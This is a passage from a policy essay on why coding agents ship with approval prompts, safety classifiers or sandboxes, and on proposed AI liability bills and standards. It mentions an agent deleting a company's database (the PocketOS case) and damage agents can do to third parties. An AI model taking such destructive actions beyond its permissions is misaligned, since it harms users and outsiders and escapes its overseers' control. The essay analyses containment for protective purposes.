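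The 25% difference in pull requests is a correlation. Productive developers may be quicker to adopt a new mode, and if they already shipped 25% more, auto mode added nothing. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality, and an agent that works unattended may divide its work into more of them. The nine-fold figure is a more direct effect of removing prompts, but longer uninterrupted runs aren't necessarily more useful.

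Some jobs do need this autonomy because they run when nobody is awake to answer the agent's prompts. Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran experiments until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready by morning.

These gains come from fewer approval prompts, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures show that a sandbox can also reduce prompts. Productivity is therefore a good explanation for why builders moved away from approval prompts, but it explains the lack of sandboxes only to the extent that they block useful work or take effort to set up.

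### Who controls the safeguard

A model developer can also improve a guardrail alone. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier after Apollo Research's tests, every user could benefit. But how far the developer can narrow an agent's access to GitHub or a hosting company depends on which tokens that service offers and which one the user creates.

Anderson and Moore describe a similar obstacle in internet security. Safer versions of the internet's naming and routing systems spread slowly because each adopter gained little until many others had joined. SSH, a tool for logging in to other computers securely, spread faster because a company benefited even if no one else used it. A local sandbox is like SSH, since one builder can add it and protect its users immediately. Credentials limited to each task are more like the safer naming system, because agents can't request narrow permissions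 until services offer them, and services have little reason to offer them without demand from agent builders. This may be why the sandboxes in coding agents restrict file changes much more tightly than they restrict credentials.

Central control also has a disadvantage, because an attacker who finds one weakness in a shared classifier can use it against every user. Anderson and Moore note that insurers dislike such risks because many customers can make claims at once. A mistake in one company's sandbox settings usually affects only that company, but a flaw in the sandbox software would be as widespread as one in the classifier.

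### Expecting models to earn more access

Some builders regard today's limits as temporary. Trębacz and colleagues want a future in which agents can have "the same level of permissions as employees", and they add in a footnote that this "far future" might come as soon as late 2026. Codex still had its sandbox in November 2026. Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review a compromise that gives up the predictability of older security systems for more flexible judgment.

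A builder with this expectation has less reason to spend years on detailed permissions. But employees have limited access too. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a reservations clerk couldn't print the passenger list. An agent as trustworthy as a good employee would still need a limited role, and an agent that works much faster than a person can do more damage before anyone notices.

Anthropic's engineers also expect agents to get more access, because people lose more by not using them as they become able to do the work of a whole team. The engineers conclude that builders should first limit the damage an agent can do, which makes it harder to explain Claude Code's default by what they believe.

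The table separates the reasons that builders have given from what others can only infer.

| Explanation | What builders have said | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts slow people down | Anthropic and OpenAI both say so | That customers would also reject a default sandbox |
| Containment takes work to maintain | Anthropic called its sandbox "high-maintenance" in March 2026 | That this is why the sandbox was still off in December |
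| Containment isn't always available | Anthropic says auto mode compensates where it is missing | Why the default lacks a sandbox on systems that support one |
| Models will earn wider access | OpenAI's researchers state it as a goal | That this expectation reduces spending on containment |
| Other people bear the damage | Not among the reasons given for these defaults | The whole explanation |

The last row doesn't refute the incentive argument, because a company is unlikely to announce such a motive. The motive also doesn't have to be conscious. A product manager who sees figures on abandoned setups every week but rarely hears about a customer's lost data could make the same choice in good faith.

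### Proposals for liability

Anderson and Moore cite a principle from legal theory that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. For agents, that could be the builder, who chooses the defaults; the user, who can override them; the employer, who assigns roles; or the outside service, which decides what a token permits. The defaults, the user's ability to override them and the token's permissions all played some part in the PocketOS deletion.

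US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft that would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

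In the earlier example, such a rule could move the outsiders' 30% of the damage to the builder, raising the builder's share from 10% to 40%. Containment would then save the builder $16 and cost $10, so it would be worth adding even if no buyer could recognize it. But the builder could also respond with a better classifier if that cut its expected payments more cheaply. A rule limited to third parties might also not help a developer whose own database the agent deletes.

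Other proposals differ in whom they would make responsible. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Making users liable would also give an employer a reason to turn on a sandbox that its staff find annoying.

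In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want to avoid overriding state laws.

The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with agents. Ordinary contract and liability law still applies to builders, but an injured party may struggle to show which company in a long chain caused the harm.

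| Measure | What it does or would do | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Advises organizations on adopting agents | Advisory |
| NIST project on agent identity | Works on how agents identify themselves and get authorization | Voluntary |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Recommends permissions limited to the current task | Expert report, no legal force |
| SAFE AI Act | Would make developers liable to third parties for models' unintended actions | Discussion draft |
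| CLAIM Act | Would make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Proposal, not law |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Would impose a duty of care | Draft, not law |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have set liability rules for AI | Withdrawn |

### Guidance and standards

Six government agencies issued joint guidance in 2026 on adopting agentic AI. Australia's Cyber Security Centre led the work, with partners including its American and British counterparts. Anthropic refers builders to the guidance, but no company has to follow it.

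The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, assigns responsibilities in more detail. It asks agent developers to limit permissions to the current task, organizations that deploy agents to prevent excessive access to the host computer, and cloud platforms to provide isolated environments. Whoever controls the product should enforce the isolation, which would make Anthropic mainly responsible for Claude Code's sandbox. The report acknowledges that least privilege isn't yet an enforceable regulation. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

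Voluntary guidance can still affect builders if customers write it into their contracts. A bank could refuse to buy an agent whose credentials it can't limit, or demand a guarantee of the kind Akerlof described. Such contracts would help individual developers less, because they usually accept a product's standard terms.

NIST, the American standards agency, has a project on how agents should identify themselves and get authorization. NIST doesn't regulate private companies, so its work will matter only if builders and online services adopt it. Many agents act through their user's account, which makes it hard for a service to give the agent less access than the person, or to tell afterwards which of them deleted a file. If the agent had its own identity, the service could do both, and a court would have better evidence of what the agent did. Anthropic's engineers haven't settled whether an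 agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and think the answer may be a mix of the two.
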